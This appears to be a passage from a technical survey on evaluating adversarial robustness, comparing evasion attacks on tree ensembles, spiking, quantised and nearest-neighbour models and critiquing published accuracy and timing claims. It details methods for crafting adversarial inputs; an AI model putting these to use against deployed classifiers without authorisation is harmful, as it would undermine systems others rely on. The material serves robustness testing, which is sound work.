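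The network's designers reported 13.1% accuracy under attack for a normally trained version and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one, on CIFAR-10 with a tolerance of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, whereas the designers had used at most 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then estimated the gradient of the loss at each step from 20,000 random perturbations, with a standard deviation equal to the tolerance. After 100 steps, this attack reduced accuracy to 0% for the normally trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

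That is two million evaluations per image, about 170 times the median for NES in the earlier table, though NES attacked ordinary networks. Running that many is practical for a tester who runs the model on their own machines, but hardly for one who pays per query.

The paper gives two accounts of the estimate. The explanation describes finite differences, which compare the model's outputs at separate points, but the printed formula averages the local gradients at those points. The two can give different results. For example, suppose a function rises with slope 1 between whole numbers and drops by 2 at each of them, so that it falls by 1 per unit overall. The average of its local slopes is +1, however many points the tester samples, while differences over a wide enough interval include the drops and give about −1. On a tree, averaging local gradients would return zero. The attack clearly worked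 on this network, but a tester attacking a model with flat regions should use the finite differences.

Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether a smooth approximation of the k-winners rule would allow an ordinary gradient search, which could require much less computation.

### Spiking networks and the width of the slope

Neurons in a spiking network output only 0s and 1s. Each neuron adds its inputs to a running total, called its membrane potential, and sends a spike when the potential passes a threshold. Researchers train these networks with the true spike on the forward pass and a smooth bump in place of the step function's slope on the backward pass, so the training method already resembles BPDA. As with temperature, choosing the width of the bump involves a trade-off between a vanishing slope and an inaccurate one.

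Copying the bump that the network's designers used in training can be a poor choice for an attacker. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of bump, then attacked each version with FGSM at a tolerance of 8/255. The table shows the attack's success rate on two of these versions.

| Bump used in the attack | Network trained with a rectangle of width 1 | Network trained with a rectangle of width 2 |
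|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, width 0.5 | 27.2% | 21.0% |
| Rectangle, width 1 | 52.4% | 48.3% |
| Rectangle, width 2 | 64.1% | 73.0% |
| Triangle | 41.3% | 37.1% |
| Arctangent | 68.6% | 59.4% |
| Fitted to the network | 79.6% | 84.7% |

Ordinary accuracy stayed between 93% and 95% whichever of the five standard bumps was used in training. A poor bump therefore harms training much less than it harms an attack, as *Attacking the Spike* (2022) also argues. For every version of the network, a wider rectangle gave a stronger attack. The experiment stopped at width 2, so it shows that a narrow rectangle weakens the attack but not whether one that is too wide would also weaken it.

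The fitted bump in the last row is a normal curve whose standard deviation equals the spread of the membrane potentials. It equals the slope of the hard spike function after averaging over normal noise with that standard deviation, so using it amounts to smoothing the spike function inside each neuron. It uses the spread of the potentials much as STA uses the feature spread. The best results also required shifting the curve half a standard deviation above the threshold, because most neurons stay below the threshold and the uncorrected slopes were concentrated there.

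With PGD's many steps, the choice of bump mattered little on the undefended network, where attacks succeeded on 99.8% of images with the training bump and 100% with the fitted one. On an adversarially trained version, they succeeded on 28.2% with the training bump and 62.2% with the fitted one, so a tester who used only the training bump would have greatly overestimated that network's robustness. HART, an earlier method that also uses the timing of spikes, did better than the fitted bump on ImageNet with a tolerance of 2/255, where PGD succeeded on 91.4% of images with HART and 87.4% with the fitted bump.

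The same paper attacks networks that accept only 0s and 1s as input, where a small step along the gradient is impossible. It uses the gradient to shortlist pixels, flips each one on the target to measure the real change in loss, and then undoes unnecessary flips. On recordings from a camera that registers changes in brightness, the attack fooled the network on 82% of inputs by changing fewer than 800 values, or 0.24% of each input.

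Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, set a separate width for every neuron, time step and input, and update it during the attack. They measure how far the gradient has vanished by the share of the bump's area that lies closer to the threshold than the neuron's potential does. This share is 0 at the threshold and approaches 1 far away. They choose an upper limit A for its average and make each bump as sharp as the limit allows:

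sharpness = ω / (average distance from the threshold).

The constant ω depends on A and on the bump's shape. The average is over the attack's steps so far, with an extra margin if the distance varies. The limit holds because the share rises more and more slowly with distance, so its average is at most its value at the average distance.

In one illustration, Wang and colleagues use an arctangent bump and set A to 0.87. For a neuron at the average distance, the slope is steepest when A is 0.5. Their setting makes the bump about 4.8 times as sharp as that but keeps 40% of the steepest slope. A sigmoid 4.8 times as sharp as its own optimum would keep only 2%. The arctangent's long tails let the surrogate stay close to the true step while keeping a usable gradient, as the softsign's did for trees.

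Even with a better slope, ordinary PGD had not converged after hundreds of steps, so they added momentum and took smaller steps for pixels whose gradients kept fluctuating. They conclude that earlier work substantially overestimated the robustness of spiking networks.

A simpler precaution is to run the attack with several different bumps and count it as successful if it works with any of them, just as one can attack a tree using several temperatures. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) tests its networks this way.

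### Quantised networks

A quantised network stores or computes its values with only a few bits. A binarised network is the extreme case, with one bit. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) suggests that binarised networks may appear robust for two separate reasons. They use hard steps, and their raw class scores were about four times as large as those of comparable networks.

Large scores can make the gradient nearly vanish even when every step is smooth. With two classes, a gap of 5 between the raw scores gives the wrong class a probability of 0.0067. Multiplying the gap by 4 lowers this probability to 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the gradient of the usual loss shrinks by a factor of about three million. Dividing all the scores by 4 during the attack undoes this without changing which class scores highest. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) chooses the divisor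 by measuring how well gradients pass back through the network, and reports stronger attacks on ordinary full-precision networks too.

Rescaling does not remove the hard steps. According to *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019), these cause problems when the network rounds its neurons' outputs, but not when it rounds only its weights. On fully binarised networks, BIM with an identity-like stand-in was weaker than SPSA, a query attack that shifts all features at once. ZOO often failed on fully quantised networks, as it did on the phishing trees, and its very small steps are a likely reason.

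### Nearest-neighbour classifiers

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and gives each input the label of the closest one. Its output is constant until a different example becomes the closest. To smooth it, the tester can let every stored example vote, with a weight that falls with distance:

weight of example i = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / T),

divided by the sum of all the weights. As T approaches zero, the closest example takes the whole vote and the original classifier returns.

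Suppose the model stores the point x = 3 with label 0 and x = 7 with label 1. Its label changes at x = 5, as in the one-split tree. The soft vote for label 1 is sigmoid(8(x − 5)/T), which is the tree's soft split with T/8 in place of τσ_j. The slope at x = 4 is therefore steepest when T ≈ 5.2, which corresponds to τ ≈ 0.32 in the tree.

With more stored examples, a high T lets distant ones outvote the closest. Suppose the nearest example is at distance 1 with label 0, and 50 examples at distance 3 have label 1. The real classifier returns 0, but label 1 gets 97% of the soft vote at T = 16, 48% at T = 2 and 1.6% at T = 1. A classifier that uses the k nearest examples needs a different weight, such as sigmoid((ρ − dᵢ)/T), where dᵢ is the distance to example i and ρ lies between the distances of the k-th and (k+1)-th nearest examples. This gives the k neighbours nearly equal votes and the others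 almost none.

Each gradient uses every stored example, so 50,000 examples with 100 features take about five million multiplications per step. Keeping only the few hundred examples nearest to x avoids most of this work. For a single neighbour, the tester can also find an upper limit on the smallest successful change without smoothing. The prediction must change somewhere on the straight line from x to a stored example with another label, and bisecting that line locates such a change.

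### Training a substitute on the target's answers

All of these stand-ins are built from the target's own structure. A tester with only black-box access can instead send the target many inputs, train a differentiable network on its outputs, attack that network with gradients and try the results on the target. Most of the queries are for training, and 50,000 of them would cost $114 at the price quoted earlier, about as much as five median NES attacks with scores. Each later attack needs only one query per candidate, so a substitute becomes cheaper than NES when there are many inputs to test.

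The weakness is that the substitute may match the target's answers while relying on different features. Suppose the target is the one-split tree, which uses only the first feature, but the inputs have a second feature that nearly always has the same value as the first. The target's answers then don't reveal which feature it uses, and the substitute might predict label 1 when 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ > 5. The closest point on this boundary to the input (4, 4) is about (4.29, 5.18), but the tree's label doesn't change there because 4.29 is below 5. An L∞ attack with a tolerance of 1.5 would move both features to 5.5 and succeed, although changing the first feature alone would be enough. Queries that vary the two features separately would remove the ambiguity.

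Tramèr and colleagues find the same weakness in larger models. Two networks with the same architecture but different random starting values can differ greatly internally, so an adversarial example usually needs a larger change to transfer between them. They say that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so these attacks usually can't disprove a claim of robustness below about 50%. The designers of the k-winners-take-all network had relied on a transfer attack from an independently trained copy. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that they had not considered an attacker who both has the training data and can query the model.

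Transfer works best when the tester can convert the target into a nearly identical differentiable model, and Tramèr and colleagues regard BPDA as one example. The full-precision version of a quantised network may also serve as such a model. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) argues that its gradients follow the quantised model's general direction, and that attacks made on it often transfer well. A tester who has that version doesn't need to query the target to train a surrogate.

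## Attack strength and running time compared with black-box, exact and discrete search

A tester who can read a tree ensemble can attack it without smoothing, using exact solvers or searches over leaves that work directly with the thresholds. Black-box attacks also avoid smoothing and run on any model. STA is therefore worth using only if it finds more adversarial examples than these methods or finds them faster. Its designers compared it only with black-box attacks.

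### STA against NES, GenAttack and random changes

Castiglione and colleagues tested random forests of 100 trees, each of depth at most 4, and XGBoost models on the German Credit, Adult and Breast Cancer datasets. They attacked each model separately with STA, NES, GenAttack and uniform random changes, and averaged the results over three folds.

GenAttack, by Alzantot and co-authors, is a genetic algorithm. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) describes it as a black-box attack that evolves adversarial inputs without gradients. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered copies of the input and queries the target to score each one. It builds the next generation by mixing features from the best copies and adding random mutations. If one copy of a loan application has an income above one threshold and another copy has an age above a different threshold,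 their offspring can have both values. Selection works only if the copies' scores differ, which they usually do when the target is a forest of 100 voting trees.

The table gives accuracy under attack at ε = 0.2, measured in percentiles, for the version of STA that computes every path.

| Model and dataset | No attack (%) | STA (%) | NES (%) | GenAttack (%) | Random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
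| Random forest, German Credit | 71.89 | 44.80 | 45.60 | 42.90 | 70.54 |
| Random forest, Adult | 77.59 | 7.07 | 7.24 | 7.63 | 43.71 |
| Random forest, Breast Cancer | 95.43 | 7.38 | 10.55 | 8.09 | 89.91 |
| XGBoost, German Credit | 75.29 | 42.29 | 41.49 | 25.39 | 72.91 |
| XGBoost, Adult | 85.28 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 44.66 |
| XGBoost, Breast Cancer | 95.95 | 7.56 | 9.14 | 7.38 | 84.53 |

Across the three tolerances, STA was stronger than NES in 13 of 18 comparisons, equal in four and weaker in one. Nine of the 13 wins were by less than one percentage point. Castiglione and colleagues single out XGBoost on Adult as a case where STA did significantly better, but the difference there is about 0.2 points. The larger wins came on Breast Cancer at the smallest tolerance and on XGBoost for German Credit at the two larger tolerances, where STA led by 4.2 and 4.5 points.

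GenAttack was stronger than STA in ten of the 18 comparisons, weaker in four and tied in three. A misprint makes the remaining one unreadable. The largest difference was for XGBoost on German Credit, where GenAttack lowered accuracy to 25.39% and STA only to 42.29%. GenAttack fooled the model on about 50% of all applicants and STA on 33%, so STA missed at least a third of the applicants that GenAttack showed to be vulnerable. Someone who ran only STA would have substantially overestimated this model's robustness.

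STA's configuration may explain part of the gap. In a separate experiment with noise in the search, accuracy on this model fell to 36.28%, and a finer temperature grid might have lowered it further. NES did about as badly as STA, which suggests that following a local slope is a disadvantage on this model. GenAttack led on both German Credit models at every tolerance, so the result is unlikely to be due to one setting.

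The random changes are a weak baseline. Castiglione and colleagues do not say how many random changes they tried on each input, and a fair random search would get as many tries as the other attacks get steps. They also do not report the number of queries for NES and GenAttack, the smoothing radius for NES or the population size for GenAttack. Either attack might have been stronger or faster with other settings.

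### The running times and the claims about them

The next table gives running times in seconds for the same models at ε = 0.2, on a cluster with Nvidia Titan V graphics processors.

| Model and dataset | STA, every path | STA, one path per tree | NES | GenAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, German Credit | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.56 | 138.58 |
| Random forest, Adult | 3.21 | 0.37 | 4.17 | 1,084.15 |
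| Random forest, Breast Cancer | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.30 | 22.81 |
| XGBoost, German Credit | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.49 | 89.68 |
| XGBoost, Adult | 2.86 | 0.39 | 4.41 | 180.72 |
| XGBoost, Breast Cancer | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1.66 | 18.94 |

In Castiglione and colleagues' own figures, NES took between 1.1 and 5.1 times as long as the full-gradient version across all models and tolerances, which does not support their claim that the full-gradient version is more than ten times faster. The ratio exceeds ten only for the sampled version on Adult, where it is about 11.

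They also claim that STA is over 100 times faster than GenAttack. The ratio exceeds 100 in six of the 18 cases and ranges from 4 to 433. GenAttack stops once it succeeds, so it runs faster when adversarial examples are easy to find. On the Adult forest, its time fell from 1,084 seconds at ε = 0.2 to 121 seconds at ε = 0.8, while STA's stayed at 3.21 seconds.

Sampling made the attack seven to nine times faster on Adult but saved no time on the two smaller datasets, compared with a claimed speedup of two to eight times. On small datasets, fixed overhead probably takes up most of the 0.3-second running time, so reducing the arithmetic makes no visible difference.

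The figures do not show whether the seconds are for one input or for a whole test set. The latter seems more likely, because the forests have the same size on all three datasets, so the full gradient for one applicant should take about as long on Adult as on German Credit. It took ten times as long on Adult, which has tens of thousands of rows, while German Credit has 1,000. Which reading is correct changes STA's time per input by a factor of more than 10,000, and so affects any comparison with other methods.

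### The exact integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues find the smallest successful change by writing the whole problem as a mixed-integer linear program. In such a program, some variables must be whole numbers and every condition is a linear equation or inequality, so a general-purpose solver can handle it. The following tree is based on their own worked example:

| Condition | Output |
|---|---|
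| x₁ < 1 | −2 |
| 1 ≤ x₁ < 2 | 1 |
| x₁ ≥ 2 and x₂ < 1 | −1 |
| x₁ ≥ 2 and x₂ ≥ 1 | 2 |

The sign of the output gives the label. The input (0, 3) has an output of −2, so an adversarial example needs an output of at least 0.

The program has one yes-or-no variable for each comparison. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ equal 1 when x₁ < 1, x₁ < 2 and x₂ < 1 respectively, and 0 otherwise. The variables l₁ to l₄ mark which leaf the input reaches. The solver minimises

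4 − p₁ − 3p₂ + 4p₃

subject to

- p₁ ≤ p₂
- l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1
- l₁ + l₂ = p₂
- l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂
- l₃ ≤ p₃ ≤ 1 − l₄
- −2l₁ + l₂ − l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0.

The objective is to minimise the squared L2 distance from (0, 3), which is 0 at the input itself, where p₁ and p₂ are 1 and p₃ is 0. The condition p₁ ≤ p₂ is included because any number below 1 is also below 2. The next lines link each leaf to the comparisons that lead to it, and the last line requires the wrong label. Only the leaves with outputs 1 and 2 give the wrong label. The smallest squared distances to them are 1 and 4, so the best solution raises x₁ to 1 and leaves x₂ unchanged.

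For a forest of 100 trees of depth 4, the program has up to 1,500 comparison variables and 1,600 leaf variables. The solver uses branch and bound to avoid trying every combination. It first allows fractional values, which gives a lower bound on the distance. It then fixes one variable at a time and drops any branch whose bound exceeds the best distance found so far. If the solver runs to completion, it has proved that no adversarial example is closer than the one it found.

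The program can also enforce rules that STA's percentile ranges do not. For a category stored in K one-hot columns, let pᵢ be 1 if column i is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Requiring the pᵢ to add up to K − 1 ensures that the altered record belongs to exactly one category.

### Why the exact problem is hard

Kantchelian and colleagues prove hardness by translating a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a tree ensemble. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "a or not b or c". They use one feature per variable, with values above 0.5 meaning true, and one tree per clause. With m clauses, each tree outputs −m on the single path where its clause is false and 1 everywhere else.

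The outputs add up to m if every clause is true, and to at most −m + (m − 1) = −1 if any clause is false. Finding an input with a positive total therefore solves the 3-SAT problem, so a fast method that worked on every ensemble would also be a fast method for every 3-SAT problem. The proof doesn't involve distance, so choosing a different norm does not avoid the difficulty.

Worst-case running time is a poor guide to running time on ordinary models, and Kantchelian and colleagues found acceptable running times for common ones. But they also produced a model for which their solver was still searching after a day on a six-core machine. It had 1,000 boosted trees of depth 6 and was trained on more than 11 million adversarial examples over the course of boosting.

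To generate that many examples, they used a faster approximate search that repeatedly changes the one feature that moves the score most. The search walks down each tree, tracking the range the altered feature may take, and abandons any branch that would require changing a second feature. The resulting model resisted changes to a small number of pixels better than any other model they tested. However, it was less robust than the original boosted trees under the L1, L2 and L∞ norms, so this kind of training could look excellent or harmful depending on the norm used to test it.

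### Cube and the leaf-tuple search

The Cube attack of Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) needs the model's scores but not its thresholds. It picks a few features at random, moves them to the edge of the permitted L∞ box and keeps the change if the score moves towards the wrong label. Moving a feature to the edge crosses every threshold in between at once, so the attack does not stall on a plateau as ZOO does. It comes with no guarantee, though, and Zhang and colleagues found it unreliable on some data. On their breast cancer model, its changes averaged 0.530, while the true minimum averaged 0.222.

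Their own attack uses the trees' structure. They describe an input by its leaf tuple, the list of leaves it reaches, one per tree. Each leaf tuple corresponds to one box-shaped plateau, so the attack can move from box to box:

1. Draw 20 random misclassified points around x, and bisect from each towards x to get closer starting points.
2. For one starting point, find its leaf tuple and move to the point of its box that is nearest to x.
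3. Find the trees whose leaf boxes stop the point from getting any closer.
4. For each of those trees, list the other leaves that overlap the combined box of all the remaining trees. Each one gives a new valid tuple that differs in one leaf.
5. Discard the tuples that get the correct label. Move to the nearest of the rest if it is closer to x than the current one, and return to step 3.
6. When no closer tuple remains, try up to 300 small random changes, and continue from any that gives a closer adversarial example.
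7. Repeat for the other starting points and return the closest result.

Suppose three one-split trees vote for the wrong label when x₁ > 2, when x₁ > 5 and when x₂ > 3, respectively. The input is (0, 0), and the attack needs two wrong votes. The search starts at (6, 4), where all three trees vote for the wrong label. The nearest point of the box to the input is (5, 3), at an L2 distance of 5.83. (Strictly, the point has to lie just beyond each threshold.) The thresholds x₁ > 5 and x₂ > 3 keep it from being any closer. Changing the leaf of the x₁ > 5 tree leads to (2, 3), at a distance of 3.61, with two wrong votes. Any further change that moves the point closer would leave only one wrong vote, so the search stops at 3.61, which is the true minimum.

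A start at (6, 1) does worse. Its box has x₁ > 5 and x₂ ≤ 3, and the nearest point is (5, 0), at a distance of 5. Getting from there to (2, 3) requires changing two trees' votes, but the search changes only one at a time. Each single change either restores the correct label or increases the distance. Unless the random changes in step 6 help, this start gives a distance 39% too large.

The search is fast because each new tuple differs from the old one in a single leaf, so the program can update the score with one subtraction and one addition. On a boosted model for handwritten digits, an average run took 159 iterations with about 368 candidate tuples each. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one iteration takes about as much computation as one full prediction, whereas HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT make 100 or more queries per iteration.

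### How close the fast attacks come to the true minimum

Zhang and colleagues measured the average L∞ change each attack needed on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. The model had 200 boosted trees for each of ten classes. All methods ran on 20 processor threads.

| Method | Access | Average change | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact program | full model | 0.014 | 375 s |
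| Leaf-tuple search | full model | 0.029 | 0.237 s |
| Cube | scores | 0.056 | 4.42 s |
| HopSkipJump | labels | 0.117 | 1.8 to 28.7 s |
| Sign-OPT | labels | 0.195 | 3.70 s |

The exact result is an average over 50 images, and the others are mostly averages over 500. HopSkipJump's running time fluctuated, and both figures in the table come from the paper. The leaf-tuple search was about 1,600 times faster than the exact program and found changes half as large as Cube's, but they were still twice as large as necessary on average. At a tolerance of 0.02, many vulnerable images could therefore pass the test.

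The gap was smaller on most other data. The changes found by the leaf-tuple search were between 1.00 and 2.15 times the true minimum for ordinary boosted models, and between 1.00 and 1.17 times for random forests. The time saved varied more. On HIGGS, a large physics dataset, the exact program took 52 minutes per input and the leaf-tuple search took 0.036 seconds, and their average changes were the same to three decimal places. On the breast cancer model, which has only four trees, the exact program took 0.013 seconds, so there is little reason to use another method.

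### Starting points

Pigmans's 2024 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Improving Adversarial Attacks on Decision Tree Ensembles*, tested how much the leaf-tuple search depends on where it starts. He attacked 100 inputs from each of nine datasets, using 2 to 100 random starts (up to 50 on the image data), and repeated each experiment 50 times. The average change to the input kept shrinking as the number of starts grew. The search found the true minimum for every input only on the breast cancer model.

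In a second experiment, he ran 1,000 starts per input and compared the results with the exact minimum. For most breast cancer inputs, nearly every start reached that minimum. For most MNIST images, none of the 1,000 starts reached it. The results from the best and worst starts for a single MNIST image could differ by as much as 0.8, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1.

Other inputs fell between these extremes and needed 50 to 200 starts on average. If one start in 50 leads to the optimum, 20 starts find it 33% of the time and 100 starts 87%. It therefore makes sense to give easy inputs a few starts and spend the saved time on those whose best result keeps improving. Pigmans suggests predicting which inputs are difficult but does not build a predictor.

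More elaborate ways of choosing starting points helped little. Changing the random distribution improved results by up to 5–7% on part of some datasets, but not on the rest. Attacking from fixed directions worked on simple data but did much worse on larger datasets. Reusing points that had worked well for earlier inputs matched or slightly beat random starts, but only with a larger pool of such points.

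### Faster exact tests since 2024

A robustness test attacks many inputs on the same model, so what the tester learns from the first few hundred can speed up the rest. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, generated 10,000 adversarial examples on each of two datasets and found that most changed the same few features. Fewer than 10% of the features were changed in more than 5% of the examples.

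Their method lets the search change only those features at first. Suppose age is not among them and an applicant is 55. Every split on age then has a known result for this applicant, so the program can remove those splits and the branches the applicant can't reach. The smaller ensemble is quicker to search, and any adversarial example found on it also fools the original. If the search finds nothing, an adversarial example that changes another feature might still exist, so the program then searches the full ensemble.

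The method ranks features by how often earlier adversarial examples changed them. It tries the top 5%, then 10%, 20% and 30%, and stops when a statistical test indicates that the smaller search misses few examples. If none of these passes, it uses the top 40%.

Cascioli and colleagues applied this pruning to the exact program and to Veritas, a method that searches for compatible leaves with the most harmful total output within a fixed tolerance. Both methods can find an adversarial example, prove that none exists or time out. The speedup averaged 7.7 times and reached 35 times. Similar pruning might help STA by leaving fewer splits to soften, but they did not try it.

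Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, timed the exact program on six datasets, including German Credit and Adult, using the open-source solver SCIP on one processor core. They fixed the tolerance, so the solver only had to determine whether an adversarial example exists within it, which may be much easier than finding the smallest change. Verifying a model took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mainly on the dataset.

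These tests were easier than STA's. Gerlach and colleagues chose tolerances at which about 10% of a standard forest's correct predictions would be overturned, whereas STA overturned about 90% on Adult at its smallest tolerance. The group also found that verification time grows exponentially, or nearly so, with both the depth and the number of trees. Boosted trees took roughly a tenth as long to verify as forests, though differences in model size may explain part of this.

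Another approach is to change the model instead of the solver. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) trains boosted ensembles whose robustness can be verified efficiently. This helps developers who can still choose the model, but not testers assessing a finished one.

### Two measures that don't convert

Castiglione and colleagues did not compare STA with the exact program, Cube, Veritas or the leaf-tuple search. They cite the exact program but do not mention the leaf-tuple search, which appeared two years earlier.

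The published figures can't fill this gap, because STA's results are accuracies at a fixed tolerance, while the leaf-tuple results are averages of the smallest change that fools the model. If two inputs on one model need changes of 0.01 and 0.19, and two inputs on another need 0.10 each, the averages are equal, but at a tolerance of 0.05 the accuracy under attack is 50% on the first model and 100% on the second. The datasets and models also differ. Both papers use breast cancer data, but Zhang and colleagues attack a four-tree model on a version with 10 features, while STA attacks a forest of 100 trees.

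A direct comparison would be easy to run. A tree only checks whether a feature is above a threshold, so a tester can replace every feature value and threshold with its percentile in the training data. The predictions stay the same, except for ties and values outside the training range. STA's percentile limit then becomes an ordinary L∞ tolerance of 0.2, and the leaf-tuple search or the exact program can run unchanged on the converted trees. The exact program would also give the true accuracy under attack, which would show how many adversarial examples STA, NES and GenAttack all missed.

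### A budget for 10,000 inputs

The table shows how long one machine would take to attack 10,000 inputs, estimated by multiplying Zhang and colleagues' average L∞ times by 10,000. The estimates assume 20 processor threads, models like theirs and inputs no harder than the ones they tested.

| Method | Forest, 100 trees of depth 8 | Boosted model, MNIST | Boosted model, HIGGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf-tuple search | 30 seconds to 4 minutes | 40 minutes | 6 minutes |
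| Cube | 1 to 2 hours | 12 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Exact program | 1 to 7 hours | 43 days | about a year |

The first column covers two forests, one with 22 features and one with 254. Both have as many trees as the STA forests, and their trees are deeper. The exact program averaged 0.34 and 2.63 seconds per input on these forests, so a tester could run it on all 10,000 inputs overnight. Castiglione and colleagues' view that exact methods are impractical is reasonable for the large boosted models in the other columns, but probably not for the forests in their own experiment. With a million inputs, the exact program would take between four days and a month even on the two forests in the first column.

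STA's budget depends on what its reported times measure. The next table uses the times for the Adult forest at ε = 0.2. Its last column assumes that each test fold held 11,000 to 16,000 people.

| Attack | If the seconds are per input | If they are per test fold |
|---|---|---|
| STA, every path | 8.9 hours | 2 to 3 seconds |
| STA, one path per tree | 1 hour | under half a second |
| NES | 11.6 hours | 3 to 4 seconds |
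| GenAttack | 125 days | 11 to 16 minutes |

If STA's reported time is per input, the leaf-tuple search would be at least 100 times faster than full STA on a forest of similar size, and there would be little reason to use STA. If the time is per fold, STA would be at least ten times faster than the leaf-tuple search, though STA would be using a graphics processor and the search ordinary processors. The second reading seems more likely, for the reason given earlier. Tuning four temperatures on a held-out set a tenth of the size adds 40% to STA's time on either reading.

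On the per-fold reading, GenAttack would also be fast enough to use, taking a quarter of an hour for 10,000 inputs. It found far more adversarial examples than STA on one of the six models, so the sensible plan would be to run both and count an input as vulnerable if either succeeds.

A tester can run a fast attack first, then use an exact one on the inputs where it fails. On the Adult forest, about 2,240 of 10,000 inputs are already misclassified, and STA finds adversarial examples for about 7,050 more. The exact attack would then take between 4 and 31 minutes on the remaining 710 or so, at 0.34 to 2.63 seconds each. Running it on all the correctly classified inputs would take between 44 minutes and almost six hours. The remaining inputs are probably harder than average, so the real time could be longer. The saving is smaller on German Credit, where STA fails on 45% of the inputs.

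This combination gives a better result than an attack alone because each input ends up with an adversarial example, a proof that none exists within the tolerance, or a timeout, and the tester can report the timeouts separately. A successful fast attack can also help find the smallest change. Kantchelian and colleagues gave the solver their approximate answer as a starting point so that it could discard worse branches from the beginning.

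### Matching the method to the test

Combining a fast attack with an exact program is the best choice for a safety report, or any other purpose that requires a proof, when the evaluator has full access to a small or medium-sized ensemble. A trial on 50 or 100 inputs shows whether the exact program is fast enough. The trial is more reliable than an estimate based on the number of trees, since Zhang and colleagues' exact searches took anywhere from seconds to almost an hour on models with 300 or 400 trees.

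If the ensemble is too large for that, the leaf-tuple search is the natural way to measure the smallest change, using extra starting points for the inputs whose results vary most. But it needs a misclassified starting point and can stop at a poor local minimum, as in the example with three trees.

STA is most useful when a test needs gradients or speed on a GPU. For instance, if a pipeline feeds the output of a tree ensemble into a neural network, a tester can soften the trees and follow one gradient through the whole pipeline. A leaf search would need a separate way to handle the network. STA also suits tests on millions of inputs, if its reported running times are for whole test sets.

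A tester who sees only the model's scores can use Cube or GenAttack, which can cross plateaus because they compare scores at distant points. NES also works if its radius is wide enough to reach the splits. A tester who sees only labels can use HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT, but on the MNIST model these needed changes 8 and 14 times the true minimum, respectively. High accuracy under either of these two attacks is therefore weak evidence that a tree ensemble is robust.

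A tester who wants to retrain the model needs many adversarial examples and can accept imperfect ones. Rajhans and Khawarev added Square Attack examples equal to 25% of the training set and retrained XGBoost on them. The gain was large on the phishing data and smaller on a network intrusion dataset, where the robustness score rose by 0.075 under Square Attack, 0.045 under ZOO and 0.081 under HopSkipJump. The gain under HopSkipJump suggests that retraining moved the model's boundaries rather than only making it resistant to one attack. The gain under ZOO is weaker evidence, because that attack often fails on trees anyway.
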